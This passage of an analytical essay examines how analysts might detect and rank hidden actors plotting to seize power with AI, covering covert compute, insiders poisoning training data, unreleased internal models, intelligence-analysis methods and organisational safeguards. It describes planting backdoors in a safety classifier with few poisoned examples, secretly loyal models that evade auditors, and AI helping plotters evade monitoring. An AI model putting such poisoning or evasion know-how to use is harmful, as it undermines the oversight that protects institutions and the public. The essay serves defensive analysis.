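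The obvious way round this is to put the chips behind a larger business's electricity meter. Parshall assumes that the business would need to use at least five times as much power as the chips. A very large training run of 10²⁷ operations, finished within two years, would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power to hide that, so inspectors could visit them all. But Parshall is describing what a government could do under a treaty that limits AI computing, and at present there is no such treaty and nobody is making those visits.

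Published work gives sizes for covert sites but no good estimate of how long one would stay hidden. The closest figure is Parshall's two years, which is a target for inspectors and not a prediction. It comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in algorithms + growth in spending)

Anyone who trains for longer than T would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Parshall puts the three yearly growth rates under a treaty that slowed progress at 6%, 50% and 3%. As continuous rates, these add up to about 0.49, so T is about two years. He puts today's rates at 37% for hardware and 200% for algorithms, which alone bring T below nine months. A covert team working at today's pace could therefore finish a worthwhile model long before an inspection programme designed around two-year training runs detected it.

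The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. The project estimates that a covert Chinese programme that began diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). Its researchers had different intuitions and remain very uncertain. By the time of their scenario, the middle estimate would amount to 1.5 million H100s, 75 times as many as in Parshall's example. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that a covert programme still couldn't keep pace with open ones that had the other 99%.

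All of this is good evidence against one kind of hidden actor, a private group that secretly builds its own frontier model. Such a group would need buildings, electricity and chips on a scale that several kinds of observers already track. A large state could hide more, but states are already near the top of most rankings.

### Using someone else's computers

Parshall distinguishes two jobs for inspectors, finding all the chips and checking that their owners use them as declared. Satellites and electricity meters help with the first. Most of the hidden actors who worry critics of the usual ranking would use computers that everyone already knows about, so detecting them is part of the second job.

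An engineer who slips poisoned examples into her company's next training run needs no new buildings or chips and almost no extra electricity, because the company was going to train the model anyway. Even if she secretly ran 16 chips of her own at a site with 100,000, they would use about 0.016% of its power, which outside observers could not notice. Only the company's records could give her away, and she may know which ones her colleagues check.

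Theft also leaves few physical traces at first. Copying a model takes network traffic and storage, and the owner still has the original. An intelligence agency may already own enough hardware to run many copies, so it wouldn't have to build anything new. Anyone can photograph the NSA's large data centre in Utah, but the photographs don't show what its computers are doing.

Renting is riskier, because the supplier can watch the customer and cut him off, as Anthropic did with the Chinese hackers who used Claude Code. Renting also leaves payment records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring and chip rentals, interviewing researchers and the people close to them, and running sting operations against chip owners willing to rent to a covert project. A plotter with a legitimate job at the company doesn't need to rent. If he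 also hires nobody, an investigator who tracks researchers' careers will see only that he kept the same job.

The physical evidence should therefore lower the rank of secret outside groups much more than the rank of insiders. It does little to lower the rank of an intelligence agency that can steal a model or recruit someone who works on one.

### What AI does to the number of accomplices

If AI can do the work of human accomplices, as in the secret military build-up that Davidson and colleagues describe, fewer people can leak the plan. In Grimes's model, at the lower leak rate, cutting a plot from 5,000 people to five reduces its chance of exposure over ten years from 18.3% to 0.02%.

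Replacing people with AI would help visible leaders keep secrets more than it would help hidden factions. A chief executive who once needed thousands of employees to cooperate might need only a handful, while a faction of five has few people left to replace. An analyst could therefore rank the most powerful people correctly and still have less warning than she would have had of a traditional coup. Hidden factions would also benefit, because five people who could already keep a secret could use AI to do the work of 5,000.

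Paying people to come forward could expose more secret plans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites the American financial regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If rewards made leaks ten times as likely as in Grimes's lower estimate, a group of 100 would have a 4% chance of exposure over ten years, but a group of five would have only a 0.2% chance. Rewards would not help against someone who works alone with AI, because there is no accomplice to come forward.

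AI accomplices can give a plot away too, because their work usually leaves a record. If an officer plans a coup with a company's AI model instead of with another officer on a walk, every question and answer may stay on a server. Humans could never read all of an AI company's logs, but AI systems can read far more of them. In the earlier example, finding no sign of a covert faction lowered the probability that one existed only from 5% to 4.7%. If AI monitoring raised the analyst's chance of noticing the faction from 10% to 60%, finding nothing would lower the probability to 2.2%.

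False alarms would still be a serious problem. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent people would flag about 100 of them in a workforce of 2,000. If there were one plotter and the monitor had a 60% chance of catching them, each person it flagged would have only about a 0.6% chance of being the plotter. Investigators would need other evidence before they accused anyone. An article in War on the Rocks about verifying AI treaties adds that better AI analysis exposes more of the inspected party's legitimate secrets, which gives honest companies and governments a reason to resist it.

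Plotters can use the same tools. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk, warns that organisations already underestimate insiders because they mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of insiders. It describes how an AI system could study an organisation's patterns of activity, advise a foreign agency on whom to manipulate, and write code that moves data out unnoticed. Whether monitoring or evasion improves faster probably depends on who has the better model and who controls the logs. A junior engineer usually has neither advantage, but a chief executive may have both, so monitoring that he controls could miss his own plot even if it exposes other people's.

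### Models that only the company knows about

Outsiders may not even know that the better model exists. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. A company has good commercial reasons to keep a model internal, since one that speeds up the company's research may be worth more as a secret than as a product. Stix and colleagues warn that internal deployment could also let a company accumulate power without anyone outside noticing.

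In 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and judged it too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to its own staff and a limited set of outside organisations. The public knew about the model because the company announced it, but a company that wanted an advantage could have said nothing.

Satellite images of data centres might show that a company has 100,000 chips, but not whether it is using them to serve customers or to run a much stronger model for a few people. Hundreds of employees might know that an unreleased model exists, and news of it could easily leak, but far fewer would know that the chief executive has a version without the usual safeguards. An analyst relying on leaks could therefore learn about the model and miss the more dangerous version.

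A hidden model makes a visible company more dangerous than it looks. It is also a reason to rank insiders who can use the model higher, but not factions without access. Stix and colleagues recommend rules on who may use internal models, an oversight board to enforce them, and confidential reports on the models' capabilities to selected government agencies. Those reports would help officials rank the company, but an ambitious official could also learn from them which model to ask for.

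### Secrecy before and after taking power

Plotters have to keep quiet while preparing, but once in power they usually have to give orders openly, because soldiers, tax collectors and judges need to know whom to obey. This is especially hard for hidden actors because an unknown engineer, for example, would have to explain why anyone should listen to her.

Hidden groups can sometimes get around this obstacle. Gaddafi's group ruled anonymously at first, and Chun and Montesinos both exercised power from behind a president. A hidden group can use someone else's authority, although that person may expose the group or turn on it.

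AI could make open obedience less necessary, because AI systems can follow secret instructions whether or not the public accepts the person who gave them. If AI systems ran most of an army and a civil service, a small group might control both while the president kept signing the laws. Until then, too many officials would notice that their orders made no sense or came from the wrong people.

A ruler's public orders come too late to help anyone ranking threats, but attempts to gain authority can show up earlier. For example, if someone changed whose commands the army's robots follow, the change would normally appear in a contract, a regulation or a software update. A president could defend that change in public, but a covert faction would have to get it past everyone who reads such documents, or hack the robots instead.

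## How analysts correct for actors they cannot see

A careful faction may leave no trace, so an analyst also needs ways to correct her own ranking. She may have left suspects off the list, believed planted evidence or given sound evidence the wrong weight. Intelligence agencies have worked on remedies for these mistakes since the 1970s, and statisticians and security engineers have added others. Some of the best-known remedies have done badly in trials, and a few can make a ranking worse.

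### Adding the missing suspects

The easiest way to fix a short list is to replace "other actors" with named classes, such as domestic intelligence agencies, foreign agencies with recruits inside AI companies, lone engineers and covert factions. The fault-tree experiment suggests this would recover probability that analysts had wrongly given to the actors they listed. But it can also make the probabilities add up to more than they should. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British intelligence analysts for the chance that a captive belonged to each of four tribes. He had to belong to exactly one, so each analyst's answers should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged 154% among analysts who worked in their own way and 177% among those who used a formal method.

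Mandel and his co-authors then replaced each analyst's figures with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This correction cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging just two or three analysts' answers gave most of that improvement. Averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from smoothing out extreme answers. But unlike averaging random numbers, averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a better order.

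A threat analyst who copies this correction should be careful with small categories, because it can reduce them to zero. Suppose she gives company chiefs 60%, heads of state 40%, generals 30% and covert factions 10%, which add up to 140%. The closest set of figures that adds up to 100% takes ten points from each, leaving covert factions at 0%. Dividing every figure by 1.4 would leave them at about 7%.

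Naming classes of actor helps only with classes somebody has thought of. To find others, an organisation can use a red team, a group that plays the adversary. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (2020), a manual for its analysts, includes red teams among its techniques. For threat rankings, a red team could start from a job instead of a famous name. Its members might play three engineers who maintain the software that filters training data, have authority over nobody, and want control of a ministry within 18 months. They would note each step at which they needed someone else's help. They might find a suspect nobody had considered, such as the contractor who installs the ministry's updates, or conclude that the engineers would fail.

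A little evidence suggests that such techniques broaden analysis. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a limited sample of intelligence publications and found that the minority using structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. However, analysts who choose these techniques may already be more open-minded, and a wider range isn't necessarily more accurate.

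Agencies have also found it hard to make dissent routine. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 surprised American intelligence, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, proposed a formal system of devil's advocates. The CIA's *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes how the initiative failed.

In 1976, the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet forces. The historian Anne Hessing Cahn later showed how far the panel overcorrected. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy could track submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might already have deployed a system that did so. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as were built. Team B's members already believed that the CIA was underrating the threat. An organisation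 that asks a red team to look for underrated hidden actors should probably have a second team check for overrated ones.

### Checking for deception

A longer list doesn't help if someone has planted the evidence about the people on it. Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst, devised a checklist for this problem. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* lists its four parts as motive, opportunity and means (MOM), past opposition practices (POP), manipulability of sources (MOSES) and evaluation of evidence (EVE).

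Suppose an AI company's chief executive tells a regulator that he has discovered a covert faction among his engineers, and asks for sole control of the company's strongest model until he has dealt with it. IrregularChat Wiki's *Deception Detection* suggests first asking whether the source has something to gain, controls the flow of information and has the resources to deceive. The chief executive meets all three conditions. The regulator could then look at how people in similar positions have behaved. Chun Doo-hwan, for instance, used a murder investigation to arrest his superior. To judge whether the source is open to manipulation, the regulator could ask who pays the security team that found the faction, and whether its members will talk without the chief executive present. Finally, it could compare the company's account with records held elsewhere.

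An honest chief executive would also fail the first test, so the checklist can't show that this one is lying. But the regulator can use it to work out what to find out before agreeing to his request.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) advises analysts to judge a source and its information separately, because an excellent source may pass on a third-hand rumour and a poor one occasionally has critical information. The primer also warns against questions that assume their own answer, such as "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" An investigator who asks which engineers are plotting makes the same mistake by assuming that some are.

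Heuer (1981) argues in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that more information and greater alertness are often not enough to detect deception, because people fit new facts into what they already believe. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it secretly controlled, hoping to make its other controlled agents look more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved. Heuer adds that people can also be too alert to deception, because they remember the successful cases and forget the many occasions when there was no deception. He recommends aids for organising evidence and, in some circumstances, a special staff to look for deception.

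It isn't clear how much any of this helps. Speakers at a National Academies workshop on behavioural-science tools for intelligence work, including tools for detecting deception, repeatedly said that no one had carefully evaluated any of the tools in the field.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer also devised the best-known method for weighing evidence, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart. She then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the fewest points against it ranks first. Finally, she checks how much the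 result depends on a few pieces of evidence and lists signs to watch for.

Here is an invented case in which an engineer at an AI company has deleted part of a training log.

| Evidence | Accident | Covert faction |
|---|---|---|
| She deleted the entries at 3 a.m. | −1 | +1 |
| She has deleted files by mistake before | +2 | 0 |
| A backup of the log shows nothing unusual | +2 | 0 |
| Total of negative ratings | −1 | 0 |

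ACH ranks the covert faction first, although most of the evidence points to an accident. The analyst rated the faction 0 on the clean backup because its members might have altered the backup too. A theory about people who could have hidden anything is hard to contradict, so it gets few negative ratings. The method is therefore biased towards well-hidden actors. Similar reasoning led analysts to dismiss Iraq's explanation of its aluminium tubes.

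Bayes' rule gives a very different answer. Suppose that an accident was 99 times as likely as a faction before the analyst looked at the evidence. Suppose also that 10% of accidental deletions and 30% of deliberate ones happen at that hour, that 40% of people who delete a log by accident have done something similar before, compared with 10% of plotters, and that the chance of a clean backup is 95% after an accident and 50% if there is a faction. The odds of a faction are then

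1/99 × 0.30/0.10 × 0.10/0.40 × 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.004

or a chance of about 0.4%. Even if the two explanations had started out equally likely, the faction would have ended up at only 28%.

The main trial of ACH used the tribal puzzle and the same 50 analysts, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly chose half of them to receive half a day's training in ACH and then use it. Everyone learned each tribe's share of the region's population, how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the captive had. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, to which the captive had a 46% chance of belonging.

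| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Took account of which evidence was most informative | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 64% | 100% |

The difference in correct answers was far too small to be statistically significant, but the difference in the use of population shares, which are base rates, was significant. The 12 characteristics alone fit the Acanda slightly better than the Conda, but the Acanda made up only 5% of the population, so someone who ignored base rates could have chosen the rarest tribe. An analyst of AI threats could make the same mistake when ranking threats, by deciding that a deleted log looks like the work of a faction and forgetting how rare factions are.

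Only five of the 25 trained analysts ignored supporting evidence, as ACH requires, so the trial is better evidence of how ACH works as people use it than of how it works when done perfectly. The sample was also small, and the puzzle was artificially tidy. Dhami and colleagues reply that a tidy puzzle should have suited ACH, since real cases also involve missing, ambiguous and deceptive evidence.

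Other trials have been no more encouraging. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) had 191 law students assess a criminal suspect, and those trained in ACH judged his guilt no differently from the rest. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on 24 people in which ACH reduced bias among novices but not among those with experience in analysis. Coulthart (2017) reviewed the research and judged ACH effective, but Mandel and colleagues call that conclusion unwarranted because the studies were weak and their results mixed.

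Parts of the method still seem worth keeping. In the trial, people trained in ACH were much better at telling which characteristics were useful, though this didn't make their final answers more accurate. An analyst could compare explanations in the table, then reach her conclusion using base rates and Bayes' rule instead of counting the negative ratings.

### Estimating how many people remain hidden

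To calculate a base rate, analysts need to know how many actors there are, but they can't count hidden ones directly. Biologists have a similar problem with fish, and they solve it with a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two independent inquiries look for employees who secretly pass information out of a company. The first finds 20 people and the second finds 15, with 5 people in both groups. The second inquiry has therefore found a quarter of the people known from the first. If it also found a quarter of everyone there was to find, the total is

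20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The inquiries have identified 30 different people out of an estimated 60, so about 30 remain hidden. The estimate is fragile, because an overlap of four people would give a total of 75 and an overlap of six would give 50. A standard approximation puts the 95% range for the total at roughly 30 to 80.

In 2014, Bernard Silverman, the chief scientific adviser at Britain's Home Office, used a version of this method to estimate the number of victims of modern slavery. He compared lists kept by the police, charities, local councils and other bodies, which together contained 2,744 potential victims, and estimated the real total at 10,000 to 13,000. Whitehead and colleagues argued in 2019 that the estimate was unreliable because the data didn't support the method's assumptions. For example, the simple formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being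 on another, but agencies often refer victims to each other. Statistical models can correct for some of the effect of these referrals, but only if the lists overlap enough to estimate how they are related.

The choice of method can change which actor ranks first, as a dispute over deaths in Peru's internal conflict shows. In 2003, the country's truth commission estimated that about 69,000 people had died, nearly three times as many as it could document, and that the Shining Path guerrillas had killed the most. In 2019, the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the data, estimated about 48,000 deaths and found that the state had killed the most. Statisticians who had worked on the original estimate rejected his analysis.

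Capture–recapture misses anyone whom neither inquiry could find, so it leaves out the best-hidden actors. If the company in the example has 40 more leakers of this kind, the three numbers in the formula stay the same and the estimate is still 60. The method also needs some confirmed cases to start with, and there is no public list of people plotting to seize power with AI.

The method may be more useful for counting routes to power than for counting plotters. Software engineers have used it since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults two reviewers have both missed. If two red teams separately listed ways to take over a government with AI, little overlap between their lists would suggest that many routes were on neither.

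### Screening two thousand employees

A company that tests every employee for signs of plotting has the same problem with false alarms as one that uses AI monitoring. If two of its 2,000 employees are plotters, a test that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people will flag an average of 1.8 plotters and 99.9 innocent people. A flagged employee therefore has less than a 2% chance of being a plotter.

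A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it is equally accurate and the company gives it only to the people already flagged, about 1.6 plotters and 5 innocent people will fail both, which raises the chance that any one of them is a plotter to about 24%. But an innocent person who gets nervous under questioning may well fail both tests for the same reason.

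The National Research Council did a similar calculation in 2003 for the polygraph, or lie detector. In its example, a government agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Polygraphs have also missed real spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991.

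How the company should treat a flagged employee depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. At a 1.8% probability of guilt, treating someone as guilty makes sense only if letting a plotter go is at least about 55 times as bad as punishing an innocent person. Someone who fears the permanent loss of democracy may think it is thousands of times as bad, and by that reasoning almost any suspicion justifies almost any punishment. The comparison leaves out milder responses, such as checking the employee's recent changes to a model, and the harm to an organisation that punishes a hundred innocent people.

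### James Angleton's search for Soviet agents

James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, had good reason to worry about hidden agents because his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, turned out to have worked for Moscow for decades. In December 1961, a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected and said the KGB had an agent connected with the CIA, codenamed Sasha, whose surname began with K. He also predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him.

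Angleton believed Golitsyn, which made the theory very hard to disprove. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted parts of Golitsyn's account, Angleton and several colleagues took this as a sign that Nosenko was one of the false defectors. The CIA held Nosenko without trial for more than three years, much of that time alone in a specially built cell. It eventually accepted that he was genuine and paid him compensation.

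Investigators meanwhile examined dozens of the CIA's own officers. Peter Karlow, whose surname began with K, had to resign in 1963, and other officers lost promotions without knowing why. In 1980, Congress let the agency compensate people whose careers the search had damaged. The search found no Soviet agent among the CIA's career staff. It probably harmed the agency's real work more than it harmed careers, because officers distrusted or turned away Russians who offered to spy for the United States. Colby, who forced Angleton out in December 1974, complained that the agency had been recruiting too few Soviet sources.

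Angleton's staff was the kind of specialist group that Heuer later said might be useful in some circumstances. Heuer had worked for 24 years as a CIA operations officer, and according to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he taught the deception practices of opposing services before he wrote a study of the Nosenko case. In that study he admitted that he had once thought Nosenko was a plant, and explained why he had changed his mind. One of his tests was to compare what the KGB would have lost through a deception with what it could have gained. Nosenko had given away a lot of valuable information, which made it less likely that the KGB had sent him.

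The harm continued after the search ended. Some former officers think the reaction against Angleton made the CIA reluctant to suspect its own people. Ames began selling secrets in 1985, and at least ten of the Soviet sources he betrayed were executed. He was fairly easy to spot because he spent far more than his salary, but the CIA looked too little, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 1994.

### Safeguards that need no suspect

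A company can avoid much of this by limiting what anyone can do alone. These limits work against people nobody suspects, including those who don't yet have a motive. They also protect innocent employees, because nobody has to decide who looks disloyal.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies require several people to approve any change to training data and any release of a new model. How much this helps depends on who chooses the approvers. Suppose three members of a faction work in a team of ten. If one of them can choose who approves her change, she will choose another member. If a computer picks one of her nine teammates at random, the chance of getting another member is 2 in 9. If the approver comes from a department with no faction members, the faction has to deceive an honest person, which may still be easy if that person approves everything without reading it.

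Tamper-evident logs make it harder to hide later changes. One common design adds to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its code, so the later entries no longer match. If an outside organisation keeps a copy of the latest code, even the person who runs the log can't rewrite it unnoticed. However, the log can't prevent someone from recording a false reason when they make the entry.

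Companies can use a similar code to check that the model they are running is the one they approved. Banerjee and Aarne note that this is much harder during training, when the model changes constantly. Saving every intermediate version would let investigators trace a change but could take an impractical amount of storage.

Independent auditors can look for secret loyalties directly, though current methods are weak. Lamerton and Roger (2026) made test models secretly loyal, and auditors who questioned the models never got them to reveal the loyalty, even after learning roughly what kind to look for. Auditors who can also inspect the training data and the model's internal workings should do better.

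Governments can reduce their dependence on any one company by buying AI from several, and employees can use one company's model to check another's work. A faction would struggle to compromise every supplier, so using several makes it much harder to control a whole government. But it also makes it easier to steal a secret that all the systems can read, because the faction needs to compromise only one supplier. If it has an independent 5% chance of compromising each of three suppliers, it has a 14% chance of compromising at least one.

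### Rules for executives

Most of these safeguards fail if the chief executive can switch them off. In their 2025 report, Davidson and colleagues recommend security that holds even against senior executives and AI research systems that refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. For governments, they recommend a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

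Companies have adopted some of this. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its model weights required approval from more than one person, and Anthropic announced a similar rule in May 2025 as part of a new security standard. But Anthropic's standard at the time explicitly did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, two of the hidden actors that worry critics of the usual rankings.

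In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that forbids them to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks. A rule like this could constrain a chief executive who relies on the company's models to do the work, unless the executive could secretly train a version without it. Guarding against that still depends on approvals, logs and audits.

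Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards while seizing power. They still expect safeguards to help, partly because there are some, such as legislative oversight, that no single person can remove. They also suggest that leaders might consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity, in which case a safeguard could prevent the motive from forming.

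These safeguards take time and money. If a company makes 500 sensitive changes a week and each needs ten minutes of review by a second person, that takes 83 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Banerjee and Aarne warn that such burdens discourage companies from adopting the safeguards. A company in a close race may worry more about the delay than about the salaries. Some safeguards also create new risks. Dividing up knowledge of the data filters makes it harder for one insider to defeat them all, but leaves fewer people who understand each filter well enough to notice sabotage.

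### Who watches the overseers

Every safeguard gives somebody new powers. The people who run the logs know what isn't recorded, and auditors who can inspect a model may also be able to copy it. Chun controlled the agency that was supposed to find disloyal officers. A covert faction would similarly have good reason to seek jobs on an AI company's security team.

Auditors can also depend too much on the people they audit. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. If an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, it can replace one who asks awkward questions.

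Automated monitors have a similar weakness. Bowers and colleagues reported in 2026 that 32 poisoned training examples could plant a backdoor in an AI classifier that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier lost so little general robustness that ordinary testing might not reveal the backdoor. A company that uses its own model to monitor its staff should therefore get at least one other monitor from outside the company.

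It is probably better to have several overseers who answer to different people and can check one another than to add more overseers above the existing ones, which only moves the problem up a level. A legislature could appoint the auditor, an outside body could keep the log's latest code, and employees could report to a regulator without going through their managers. California's AI safety law of September 2025, SB 53, legally protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers. Dividing oversight this way would make it hard for one person to control all the checks, although a head of government who controlled the legislature and the regulator could still do so.

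### A worked ranking

RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* recommends combining red teams and similar techniques with carefully worded questions, probabilities and explicit uncertainty. Suppose an analyst putting together a ranking asks whether someone in a rich democracy with a leading AI industry is already plotting to seize power with AI and would succeed if nobody intervened.

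An analyst needs a detection probability for each class of actor, and an organisation can measure some of these. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to see whether data filters catch them. A company could similarly stage harmless imitation plots and count how many its staff notice. If they noticed six out of 20, the estimated detection probability would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. Real plotters might be more careful than the testers, so the true probability could be lower.

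All the inputs in this table are invented. The fourth column uses Bayes' rule, given that the analyst has found no warning signs and assuming no false alarms. The low end of each result combines the lowest chance of a plot, the highest chance of detection and the lowest chance of success. The high end uses the opposite extremes.

| Class | Chance of a plot before looking | Detection probability | Chance of a plot after silence | Chance of success | Chance of a plot that would succeed |
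|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government and close aides | 4–10% | 50–80% | 0.8–5.3% | 20–40% | 0.2–2.1% |
| AI company chiefs | 3–8% | 30–70% | 0.9–5.7% | 10–30% | 0.1–1.7% |
| Faction in a domestic intelligence agency | 1–5% | 10–40% | 0.6–4.5% | 5–20% | 0.03–0.9% |
| Foreign agency with recruits in an AI company | 5–20% | 20–50% | 2.6–17% | 1–5% | 0.03–0.8% |
| Engineers, alone or in a faction | 2–10% | 10–40% | 1.2–9.1% | 1–10% | 0.01–0.9% |
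| Generals | 1–3% | 50–80% | 0.2–1.5% | 5–20% | 0.01–0.3% |

With these inputs, the head of government and the company chiefs come first, but their ranges overlap so much that the order between them means little. The same is true of the three hidden classes below them. Generals fall to last because the analyst thought they were unlikely to attempt a coup in such a country and fairly likely to be noticed. She would rank them much higher in a country with a history of military coups.

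The table also shows that the engineers' final range depends much more on their chance of success than on their chance of being detected. If nobody could ever detect a plot by engineers, the top of their range would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. Suppose instead that a red team of engineers got a harmless secret loyalty through every check at a company and into a test version of a government system, and the analyst raised the engineers' chance of success to 10–20%. Their final range would become 0.1–1.8%, almost the same as that of the company chiefs.
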